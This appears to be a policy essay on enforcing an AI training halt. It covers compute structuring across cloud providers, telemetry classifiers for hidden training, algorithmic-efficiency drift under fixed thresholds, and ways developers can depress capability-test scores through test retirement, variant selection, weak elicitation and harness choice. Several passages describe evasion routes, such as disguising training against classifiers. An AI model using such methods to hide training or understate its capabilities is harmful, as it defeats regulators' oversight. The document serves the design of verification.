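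If a teacher model's weights are public, its developer can't block distillation by closing accounts or altering answers, because anyone can run the model on their own chips and read its full output probabilities. A halt could still restrict what people train with those outputs, but only where inspectors can see the training data.

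## Training runs divided into smaller parts

Distillation reduces the computation a developer needs, but a developer can also leave the amount unchanged and divide the run into parts, so that anyone who sees only one part sees an amount below the trigger. Researchers call this compute structuring, after a practice in banking. American banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, and a customer who wants to avoid the report may deposit $9,000 on several different days. US law makes this an offence even if the money was honestly earned.

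Compute structuring depends on a false or missing declaration, not on a gap in the definitions. The EU and California totals already cover successive stages of training, so a developer that divides a run and declares the full total gains nothing. Apart from the developer, the company that rents out the chips is the most likely to notice. If a developer divides a run equally among three such companies and nobody adds up the parts, each company sees only a third of the compute, an undercount factor of 3.

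Seferis and Fist (2026) describe three forms of compute structuring in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. In the first, a developer runs several jobs one after another, each continuing from the partly trained weights of the last. Seferis and Fist consider this the simplest and cheapest form because the training hardly changes. In the second, jobs run at the same time across different cloud accounts or providers and periodically share their results. In the third, the developer disguises training as another kind of work.

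### What cloud providers already record

A cloud provider knows which chips a customer rented and for how long, because it bills for them. It also holds customers' names, payment details and IP addresses. To keep its machines running, it tracks power use and network traffic, and some providers track how busy each chip is. Providers do not normally look at customers' code or data.

A compute provider can calculate from the bill alone the most training a customer could have done. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) therefore proposes setting the reporting threshold in total operations, since providers already charge by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. For example, 5,000 H100 chips rented for four weeks come to 3.36 million chip-hours, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations at peak speed. The customer probably ran half that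 many or fewer, and could not have run more than the full amount.

### Telling training from other work

A bill does not show whether the customer was training a model or running one. Seferis and Fist propose a test in which the provider first asks the customer, and records the job as training if the customer says it is. Otherwise the provider checks three measurements: total operations, operations per second, and the capacity of the network connecting the machines. If all three are above set levels, the job counts as training. If only one or two are, the job is "potentially training" and needs a closer look.

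The level for total operations is set far below the legal threshold, at about 10²⁴ for a threshold of 10²⁶, because the provider may see only one part of a run. Measured speed matters more for sequential jobs, because cutting a run into consecutive jobs makes each job shorter but no slower, so every part still runs at the speed of the whole run.

The test produces false alarms by design. If the provider assumes peak speed, a customer passes 10²⁴ operations by renting 1,000 H100s for twelve days, and many companies that only run models for their customers would rent that much. Seferis and Fist accept this because few companies can afford frontier training, so they expect the number of inspections to be manageable. That seems optimistic for a threshold much lower than 10²⁶.

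A more precise classifier would reduce the number of inspections. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on once-a-second readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, covering training, inference and unrelated work such as video rendering. Nearly half of the training runs were disguised. The classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

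It works largely because training takes about three times as many operations per token as running the model, and the extra operations use energy. A developer can spread that energy use over time but can't avoid it without giving up the training.

Disguises still reduced accuracy in some cases. When Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on kinds of disguise it had not been trained on, it caught 95.2% on average, excluding attacks designed with knowledge of how the classifier worked. It caught only 43% to 87% of those attacks, but caught them all after training on examples of the same disguises. The classifier did best on jobs that used several data-centre chips at once, scoring 99.6% or higher, which is encouraging because large training runs always use many chips.

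These tests used no more than eight chips at a time and about 117 chip-hours in total, so they are weak evidence about a cluster of 10,000 chips. If the false-alarm rate of about 3% held for whole jobs, and 10 of 1,000 large jobs were training, the classifier would flag about 40 jobs, of which only 10 would be training.

Reinforcement learning could be harder to recognise as training, because generating rollouts is inference. A classifier that separated training from inference might miss a large part of a post-training run even if the developer disguised nothing.

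### Adding up linked jobs

After a provider flags the jobs that might be training, someone has to work out which belong to the same run. Seferis and Fist propose adding up the computation used by one customer's flagged jobs that ran in sequence. For jobs that ran at the same time, their method adds up only those that exchanged more than a set amount of data, since parts of the same run have to share their progress. It then combines the two sums. If the total computation or the average speed is too high, the customer is due for an inspection.

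Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ operations and a developer buys 4 × 10²⁴ from each of three providers. Each provider sees 40% of the threshold and has nothing to report. A central body that received all three records would see 1.2 × 10²⁵. But the total is calculated separately for each customer, so if three subsidiaries signed the contracts, the central body would also need to know that they shared an owner. Financial regulators have the same problem with shell companies, and Erben, Negele and colleagues suggest that identity checks on cloud customers could cover their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control a company.

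The speed limit is meant to catch developers who stay under the total by training slowly. Seferis and Fist would set it so that a prohibited run would take at least three to four years, and they expect the field to have advanced by then. The table below shows how many H100s running at peak speed would reach each threshold in exactly three years.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Average speed over three years (FLOP/s) | H100s at peak speed |
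|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 1.06 × 10¹⁸ | About 1,070 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.06 × 10¹⁷ | About 107 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.06 × 10¹⁶ | About 11 |

With a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, a regulator would have to examine only customers with more than about a thousand chips. With the 10²⁴ ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, it would have to examine anyone who rented a dozen, including many universities and small companies. A lower ceiling therefore makes the regulator more dependent on a good classifier.

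### The five assumptions

Seferis and Fist say detection is likely feasible if five conditions hold. They base this on how training works and have not tested the method on real cloud records.

| Assumption | How well it holds |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training | Plausible because of the cost, but it leaves out developers with their own data centres |
| Providers can record the main measurements of each job without reading customers' data | Mostly true already |
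| Providers know who their customers are | Partly true, since they collect names and payment details but may not know who controls a company |
| Providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body | Only partly in place |
| Developers want to finish training within about 18 months | True while AI advances quickly, but less so during a halt |

The biggest practical gap is the lack of reporting between providers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also concludes that jobs running in parallel on different clouds will be hard to link unless the providers share information. The main obstacle to sharing it is political, because the providers are in different countries. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU could not build a reporting system alone.

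Under a proposed US rule described in ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud*, American cloud providers would have had to report foreign customers' large training runs within 15 days and make their foreign resellers do the same. The proposal took its compute threshold from a now rescinded executive order. It covered only foreign customers, and it would have missed a run divided into parts below the threshold. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* recommends that the US also monitor use below the threshold, partly to detect customers who divide their use to avoid reporting.

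The same recommendation is aimed at a less obvious problem. A foreign developer could send its smaller jobs to American clouds and train on the chips this frees up at home. The cloud providers' records would be accurate but show no training.

### When the parts barely communicate

Seferis and Fist say their method would fail if the parts of a run could train almost independently, because parallel jobs can be linked only by the data they exchange. In ordinary training they exchange an enormous amount. Newer methods cut this several hundredfold, but Seferis and Fist argue that a frontier model would still exchange enough to stand out even after a thousandfold cut. *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, by contrast, says that developers could probably hide these patterns and that the newer methods make parallel structuring significantly more feasible, though it describes the likelihood of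 anyone trying as uncertain.

Seferis and Fist's argument relied partly on dispersed training having worked only for models of up to a billion parameters at the time. Covenant-72B, a model trained in a dispersed run and published in 2026, has about 73 billion parameters and matched the quality of Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. This is still far behind the frontier, but the gap is smaller than the one they described.

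Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, judges that a developer with dispersed hardware could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold, though at a higher cost than in a single data centre. The largest published distributed run used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about half the lowest proposed ceiling and a twentieth of the EU threshold. Rahman extrapolates far beyond that run using efficiency estimates from much smaller experiments.

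### Rented and owned hardware

The two conclusions could both be right, because they mostly concern different situations. Seferis and Fist assume that the developer rents its chips from a provider that keeps and reports records. Rahman assumes that the developer owns the chips and has not told the regulator about them. In that case there is no provider to classify the jobs or add them up, so even a perfect version of the Seferis and Fist method would have no data.

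Rahman also co-wrote the classifier study, which makes the same distinction between cloud customers and owners. A cloud customer controls only its own software, and the provider can read the chips directly, whereas an owner controls the whole machine and could send a regulator false readings. Rahman and Tajdari say their results apply to owners only if the chips have protections that prevent tampering with the measurements or the monitoring software.

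Companies that both develop models and run clouds, such as Google, fall between these two cases. Erben, Negele and colleagues warn that a provider's records are less useful as a check when the provider and the developer are closely integrated or the same company. An outside auditor would have to confirm the records.

Split training runs are hardest to detect when a government is hiding them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors would struggle to classify jobs from readings such as power use if a government were trying to deceive them, though temporary access to the code would help. They also describe compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips did and inspectors check it, for instance by re-running some of the declared jobs. The owner then has to show that the unexplained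 chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run.

Accounting for a site's chip time becomes demanding when the compute ceiling is low. A site with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, and a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 281,000 at peak speed. The owner would have to account for 99.7% of the site's time to rule out one such run, or about 99% if the inspectors accepted that chips reach only a third of peak speed. For a run of 10²⁵ operations, the figures are about 97% and 90%.

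An inspector can do this only at sites that the regulator knows about. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues already treats chips that work together over a network as a single cluster. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rahman points out that banning such a network does not make the ban enforceable. To deal with unregistered hardware, he proposes chip registries, memory limits, inspections and whistleblowers.

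### Writing a rule for divided runs

A rule should count everything that trained the same weights as one run, regardless of which company did the work, where or when. It should also cover weights that a developer trained separately and later merged. The EU's cumulative count largely does this, but cloud providers should also have to report jobs well below the trigger, because otherwise the regulator won't receive reports of the parts it has to add up. A halt could also copy the banking law and make it an offence to divide a run to avoid a report.

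The developer, too, should have to declare the run, because only the developer always knows which jobs belong together. The EU already requires most providers of general-purpose models to document their training compute and provide the figures on request, even below 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben, Negele and colleagues recommend that a developer notify the regulator once it commits resources to pre-training or, if the work is spread over several compute providers, once it is reasonably certain that the combined total will exceed the threshold. For a halt, this duty would need to start at a lower threshold, and the developer would need approval before beginning the run.

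An inspector can also compare a developer's declaration with the cloud providers' bills. Erben, Negele and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between two estimates of the same run as evidence of a breach, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. That threshold is too lenient for divided runs, because a developer that declared only one of three equal parts would produce just a threefold gap.

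The third answer is to limit how long a run may last. Without a rule, competition sets the limit, because a long run loses out to a shorter one that starts later with better chips, better methods and a larger budget. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run that makes sense:

T = 1 / (h + s + i)

Here h, s and i are the continuous annual growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At current rates, with hardware efficiency growing 1.37-fold a year, software efficiency threefold and spending 3.5-fold, T is about four and a half months. If a halt slowed growth to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, respectively, T would rise to 740 days.

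The more effective a halt is, therefore, the more it weakens the fifth assumption. If a halt stopped progress entirely, the formula would set no limit, and a developer could train for as long as its chips lasted. Seferis and Fist's speed limit would still catch a two-year run, because it allows for three to four years, but it would not catch a ten-year one. A rule could close this gap by making each approval expire after a fixed period and counting any further training of the same weights toward the original total. Regulators would have to keep cloud records for the whole halt, because the first part of a divided run might be years older than the last.

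## Algorithmic progress under a fixed threshold

Better training methods shorten the longest training run worth attempting. They are also the main cause of drift, because they let developers train increasingly capable models without crossing a fixed threshold.

### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a newer method needs than an older one to reach the same capability. If one model takes 10²⁵ operations and a model trained a year later matches it with 2.5 × 10²⁴, efficiency has risen fourfold. Effective compute corrects for this:

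effective compute = actual compute × gain in efficiency since the base year

The later run therefore has an effective compute of 10²⁵, the same as the earlier one. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, the compute needed to match an old run C(0) after t years is

C(t) = C(0) / gᵗ

A threshold that ignores g drifts at that rate. The difficulty is that nobody knows g very well.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

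Most proposals take their estimate of algorithmic progress from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They looked at how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next word in standard texts. Larger models and more data both improve prediction. The researchers assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data, both growing exponentially, and fitted the two growth rates. Training compute is proportional to parameters times data, so adding the two rates gives the growth rate of effective compute. For example, if better methods doubled the effective number of parameters every 24 months and the effective amount of data every 12, effective compute would double every 8.

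They estimated that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7× a year, which people usually round to 3×, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×. Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4× a year in 2025, and that an estimate based on the falling prices of open models came to about 3×.

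The 2024 study covers only pre-training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark scores instead, which also reflect later training. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale and then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain in efficiency is then e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

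The range around that figure is 1× to 50×, mostly because k is uncertain. The gain is 4× a year with the value of k from Meta's Llama 2 family and 20× with the value from Llama 3.1. Ho, Denain and colleagues don't know why the Llama 3.1 value is so different. They trust it less but saw no strong reason to leave it out.

The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of a composite benchmark index, MIRI picked the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with the least compute so far, and drew a line through them. The compute needed fell 16× a year on the median line and about 60× a year in a weighted average. The post's forecast for the following year is about 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

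### Frontier and catch-up progress

MIRI measured catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability level that some model has already reached. The 6× estimate is closer to frontier progress, the gain in efficiency among the most capable models, whose developers have nobody to follow. Catch-up progress should be faster, because followers know which methods worked and can distil from the leaders' models. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models.

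A halt has to deal with both catch-up and frontier progress in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose the best model when the halt begins took 10²⁶ operations to train and the ceiling is 10²⁵. A developer training at the ceiling would match that model once efficiency had risen tenfold, which takes ten months at a catch-up rate of 16× a year. Efficiency would then improve at the frontier rate. After another year at 6×, the developer could train the equivalent of a model that would have taken 6 × 10²⁶ operations when the halt began, without exceeding the ceiling.

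Catch-up might slow during a halt, though. MIRI measured it while the leaders were still training larger models and publishing some of what they learned. Followers under a halt could still learn from the models that existed when it began, but they would have no new leading models to copy.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Some of the gap comes from what each study counts. Part of the catch-up gain, for instance, comes from reasoning models that use less compute in training but more per answer at inference, which the threshold doesn't cover. Developers also train newer models with popular benchmarks in mind, which makes the models look more capable than they are in ordinary use.

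The apparent importance of better methods also depends on the performance level chosen. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, better methods look unimportant when the target is easy, because early models could reach it with a little more compute, but appear to explain almost everything when the target is hard.

Data is also scarce, since most developers do not disclose their training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that lines fitted to a handful of models sometimes give absurd results, such as a gain of 30,000× a year. Anson Ho, who wrote it and led the 2024 and 2025 studies, acknowledges weaknesses in both studies. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Another researcher has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be up to nine times slower than estimated. Ho's best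 guess, including post-training, is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

The gain from better algorithms may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that trend continued up to 10²³ operations, the total gain would exceed 20,000×. The switch to transformers and a later correction to the balance between model size and training data account for nearly all of that gain.

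If much of the measured progress came from using the same few ideas at ever larger scale, a ceiling on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and the historical rates would overstate the drift during a halt. Large gains would also arrive in occasional jumps, which a smooth forecast would miss. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so the figure for 10²³ is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Ho also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which scale cannot explain. He suspects that better data contributed more.

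*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reviewed the estimates in October and found that they still differ by a factor of ten.

### What two years do to a 10²⁵ threshold

The table shows how many operations it would take to match a 10²⁵ run of today at four of the published rates.

| Yearly gain | Estimate | After one year | After two years | Undercount factor after two years | Time until it fits under 10²⁴ |
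|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 9 | 25 months |
| 6× | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 36 | 15 months |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 6.3 × 10²³ | 3.9 × 10²² | 256 | 10 months |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 3,600 | 7 months |

Even the slowest rate produces a larger undercount than most of the deliberate methods in earlier sections, and the developer only has to keep up with the field. At the fastest rate, the run would take fewer than 10²² operations within two years, so the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would not even require permission for it.

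The higher rates cannot last. After five years of 60× annual gains, a single H100 could train a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today in about 13 seconds. But those rates may hold for a year or two, which is long enough to make a fixed threshold ineffective.

DeepSeek-V3, for example, came out 21 months after GPT-4 and was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is about 2.1 × 10²⁵, so training compute fell sevenfold, or about 3× a year. DeepSeek-V3 was also the stronger model, so the gain at equal capability must have been larger. Cohere gave similar examples in 2024, including its own Aya 23, which has 8 billion parameters and outperformed the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, though parameter counts are only a rough guide to training compute.

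Models from 2026 in the same position are harder to name because few developers publish the necessary figures. Cursor's Composer 2.5 may be the best candidate, but without a published count of its training operations, nobody outside the company can say whether the total is below 10²⁵.

### When drift becomes gaming

When a developer publishes a more efficient training method and others adopt it, a fixed compute threshold permits more capable models, but the regulator can see the change. A developer can game the rule by hiding the method so that the regulator keeps using an outdated estimate of efficiency. Suppose the regulator lowers the threshold by 3× a year, based on published models, while one developer privately improves its training efficiency by 6× a year. After two years, that developer can train a model with four times as much effective compute as the regulator thinks the threshold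 allows.

Developers already keep their methods secret from competitors, so hiding one like this would take no special effort. It would also usually be lawful unless the halt required disclosure. The developer's own engineers would be the most likely to notice. Erben, Negele and colleagues also propose investigating models that perform too well for their declared compute, but compute estimates based on test scores are so rough that a fourfold gap would justify an inspection without proving anything.

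Developers could also move the research. Barnett warns that researchers might relocate to countries that refuse to cooperate or are hard to monitor. If they publish there, developers bound by the agreement can use the results without having done any forbidden research. A developer could also save up improvements during the halt and apply them all at once when it ends.

### A scheduled fall in the threshold

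The most direct fix is to write the expected gain into the rule, so that the threshold falls by a factor of g each year. If g is 3, a ceiling of 10²⁵ would fall to 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years. Companies would know the schedule in advance, and officials would not have to argue for each reduction.

The drafters still have to choose g. If they choose 3× a year and the true figure is 6×, developers gain a fourfold margin after two years and a sixteenfold margin after four. If they choose 16× and the true figure is 3×, the ceiling is about 28 times lower than necessary after two years, and inspectors have to watch many harmless projects. Drafters who, like Scher and colleagues, would rather set the ceiling too low than too high should pick a rate near the top of the range.

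A ceiling that falls in yearly steps also encourages developers to finish large runs just before each step. Monthly steps would reduce this incentive, because a ceiling that falls 3× a year would drop by about 9% a month, too little to be worth rushing for.

Regulators could correct the schedule with their own measurements. Erben, Negele and colleagues raise the possibility of ablation studies, in which researchers train the same model with and without a particular technique to see how much compute it saves. They warn that these studies are prohibitively expensive for the largest models, and smaller studies would miss gains that appear only in large models.

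No fixed schedule would work if progress sped up sharply. Tadepalli models what happens when AI systems do a growing share of AI research while the number of chips and human researchers stays constant. Progress accelerates indefinitely only if the range of research tasks AI systems can do and the amount of research they do per chip both grow fast enough. This happened in 49% of his simulations. The largest source of uncertainty was the rate of efficiency progress, which ranged from too slow for any acceleration to fast enough for acceleration in 85% of cases. His model leaves out limits on the compute needed for training and experiments. A halt would tighten those limits, so 49% is probably too high for a world with a halt.

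Lowering the ceiling eventually becomes impractical. Barnett expects compute-based rules to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card can train a dangerous model. Long before that, the ceiling would fall to amounts of compute that universities and small companies use every day.

### A threshold that follows the frontier

Erben, Negele and colleagues recommend that the EU set its threshold to catch the 10 to 20 most advanced models, review it twice a year, and begin by raising it to 10²⁶. They want the number of models covered to match what regulators can examine. Training compute for the leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so the threshold would keep rising. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

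Covering only the top 20 models makes sense for a reporting rule meant to find new risks, but it would not work for a halt. A model as capable as last year's best would drop out of the top 20 and become legal to train, although it would be just as dangerous. Erben, Negele and colleagues accept that capabilities will spread to smaller runs, and they would lower the threshold only as a last resort, after trying other regulatory tools. A halt has no later stage at which those tools could make up for allowing a dangerous model to be trained.

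A moving threshold would also be easy to influence. One version would be set at a tenth of the largest known training run, so a developer could raise everyone's limit by announcing a very large run. If the threshold were reviewed regularly, developers could time their runs and disclosures around the reviews. Erben, Negele and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment by an expert body, which avoids a fixed schedule, but developers could still disclose strategically.

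During a halt, the largest legal run would stay at the ceiling, so a threshold tied to the frontier would not change. Algorithmic progress would then keep raising the capability that developers could reach within that threshold.

### Limits on research

The third repair is to slow algorithmic progress itself. Barnett thinks any halt lasting more than a few months would need some restrictions on research. One objection is that research is hard to observe. Scher, who also worked on the draft agreement, examines in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) how one government could check that another was complying.

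Algorithmic research can be hard for inspectors to detect because much of it needs little compute. Scher cites a study which found that around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ operations, to develop. Eight H100s could do that much work in about 35 hours at peak speed. The draft agreement starts to require permission at ten times that number of operations, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s.

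Testing whether an idea works at scale takes much more compute. Industry engineers report that many ideas do well in small experiments and then fail in larger ones. If the most important innovations depend on scale, as the comparison of transformers and LSTMs suggests, researchers would need larger clusters to find or confirm them, and inspectors would be more likely to notice.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms. Eight target secret projects, twelve target organisations that have declared themselves, five target the use of declared chips, and three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the most effective against secret projects. Governments could copy the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For declared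 organisations, he favours automated review of code and of what people ask AI models to do, with human inspectors stepping in only when the software flags something.

Inspectors could address the eight-chip problem indirectly by reviewing the code of large training runs on monitored clusters for methods that were not known when the halt began. A team could still develop a better method in secret, but it would risk exposure if it used the method at scale. Inspection would fail if the team also had a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

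Research restrictions can be useful even if some people evade them. Scher guesses that criminalizing such research would cut the effort to 1–10% of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. If efficiency triples every year, it rises tenfold in 25 months. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, a field at a tenth of its size would need 21 years for the same gain. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If progress varied with the square root of effort, the tenfold gain would take about six and a half years. Either slowdown would give a scheduled ceiling far more time before it reached everyday computing.

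These powers have serious drawbacks. Scher acknowledges that governments could use them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He also leaves open which research an agreement should ban, and every inspection method depends on that definition. A narrow ban would leave room to relabel forbidden work, while a broad one would stop a lot of harmless science.

AI systems that can do research would make enforcement even harder. Today a secret programme needs both chips and skilled people, and Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could advance the frontier, few enough to keep track of. Once AI systems can do the research, a secret programme needs only chips. Scher suggests that an agreement could try to prevent such systems from being built, for instance by limiting code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring low scores on tests of AI research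 ability. He adds that no test can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do.

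## Benchmark scores and capability tests as triggers

Algorithmic progress weakens a compute ceiling, but it does not weaken a test-score trigger in the same way. A well-chosen test would detect a gain in capability whether it came from more compute, better methods, distillation or better tools. A test score also measures the danger more directly than compute does. If a regulator fears AI systems that can break into computer networks, a tester can count how many practice networks a model breaks into.

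A developer has much more influence over a test score than over the evidence of a large training run, because chip sellers, cloud providers and power companies all hold records of the run. A score exists only if somebody runs a test, and the developer often decides which test to run, which version of the model to use, how much effort to put in, what software to use, how to grade the answers and whether to publish the result.

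So far, developers have mostly wanted high scores because they help sell models. A halt trigger would make low scores valuable, and a developer could make the same kinds of choices to lower its scores.

### Choosing the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repair tasks from open-source projects. A model gets a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI released the set in 2024 and used this kind of score to track progress under its safety framework, but stopped reporting the scores in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many of the hidden tests rejected correct repairs and that models had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation when it estimated, in *Separating signal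 from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of that set's 731 public tasks were also broken.

OpenAI gave good reasons both times and published its evidence. But if test scores could trigger a halt, a developer with the same freedom could retire a test just as its model's score approached the trigger. No developer is known to have done this. Outsiders would notice the change, but they could judge the reasons only if the developer published its audit. It would be safer for the regulator to control the list of tests and keep an old test in force until it approves a replacement.

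A test also stops tracking capability when models get nearly everything right. The longest hacking tasks used by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) take 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed almost all of them, so AISI could not tell at what length the models would start to fail. A developer could make such a model much more capable without changing its test result. This doesn't matter if the trigger is well below the test's upper limit, because the halt would already have begun. But a trigger based on projects that take weeks would need tasks of that length, which are expensive to write and run.

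### Choosing the version of the model

Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model a rating, like a chess player's. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), Meta had submitted an "experimental chat version", and the public version ranked 32nd.

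LMArena responded that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to suit human voters (reposted by Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (reported by The Decoder).

People caught the difference because they could try the released model themselves, but a regulator may have to judge a model that nobody outside the company has used.

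Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the Llama 4 case was part of a wider practice. In the run-up to that release, Meta tested 27 private variants on the site, and the site did not require it to publish their scores. If a developer tests N variants and publishes only the best, the published rating is

β_best = max(β₁, β₂, …, β_N)

where each β is a variant's measured rating. Measured ratings include some luck, so the expected value of the highest is above the expected value of any one of them, even if all the variants are identical. For example, if 27 identical models each get a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average. The lowest will be about 20 points too low.

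To measure the effect, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena, which runs the website, replied that the two identical copies had scored within the normal margin of error and that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for. It estimated that selection adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain disappears as new votes arrive. It also criticised a simulation in the paper for using an arbitrary spread between variants. The paper does give two incompatible simulation results, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. Most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

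Arena is probably right that luck adds little once thousands of people have voted. But it also says that large gains come from finding a model that really is better. That is a bigger problem for a halt than luck, because a developer that knows which of its 27 variants is weakest could submit that one and keep the strongest. Capability tests also don't usually keep collecting votes for months, so a lucky low result would stand.

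Versions of a model can also differ in their safeguards. A model that refuses to help with hacking will do badly on a hacking test even if it has the skill. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and received both the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards. Tests that could trigger a halt should use a version with fewer safeguards, because people who obtain a model's weights can often remove them.

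### Elicitation effort

Elicitation includes writing better prompts, fine-tuning the model for the task and giving it tools or more time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that the worst behaviour testers find in a model is typically only a lower bound on the harm it could do, so testers may find something worse with more effort.

AISI has measured how much the effort matters by varying the number of tokens a model could use on each task. About 8% of the hacking tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. A tester who stopped at the smaller budget would have recorded the later successes as failures.

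Newer models gained more from large token budgets than older ones did, and the latest kept improving beyond 100 million tokens. A test with a fixed budget would therefore underestimate the abilities of the newest models the most. AISI itself uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it measures how long a hacking task models can handle.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites 2024 work in which METR found that, on some tasks, changing the elicitation affected results much more than changing the model version. A developer that wants a low score can therefore run a short test with little elicitation and report the result accurately.

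Companies' safety policies do little to prevent tests from underestimating a model's capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one policy half marks for elicitation. In that policy, the company promises to use prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools to avoid underestimating a model, but it offers no evidence that this would match the effort of someone who wanted to misuse the model.

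### Test harness and settings

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise the conversation when it gets too long.

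ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each setting for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a rule set the trigger at 50%, Astra would cross it at three of the six settings with the Standard harness and at all six with the Provider Adapter. The lowest score was at the "low" setting, not at "none", so a tester cannot assume that scores rise steadily from one setting to the next and try only a few.

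ARC Prize has good reasons to use both harnesses. The shared one gives a fair comparison between companies, and the other shows how well a model does with the features its maker built for it. A decision to halt should use the second result, because the decision concerns what people could do with the model. They would have every reason to use the better harness, which also cost less, at about $19,000 for the 99.9% run compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

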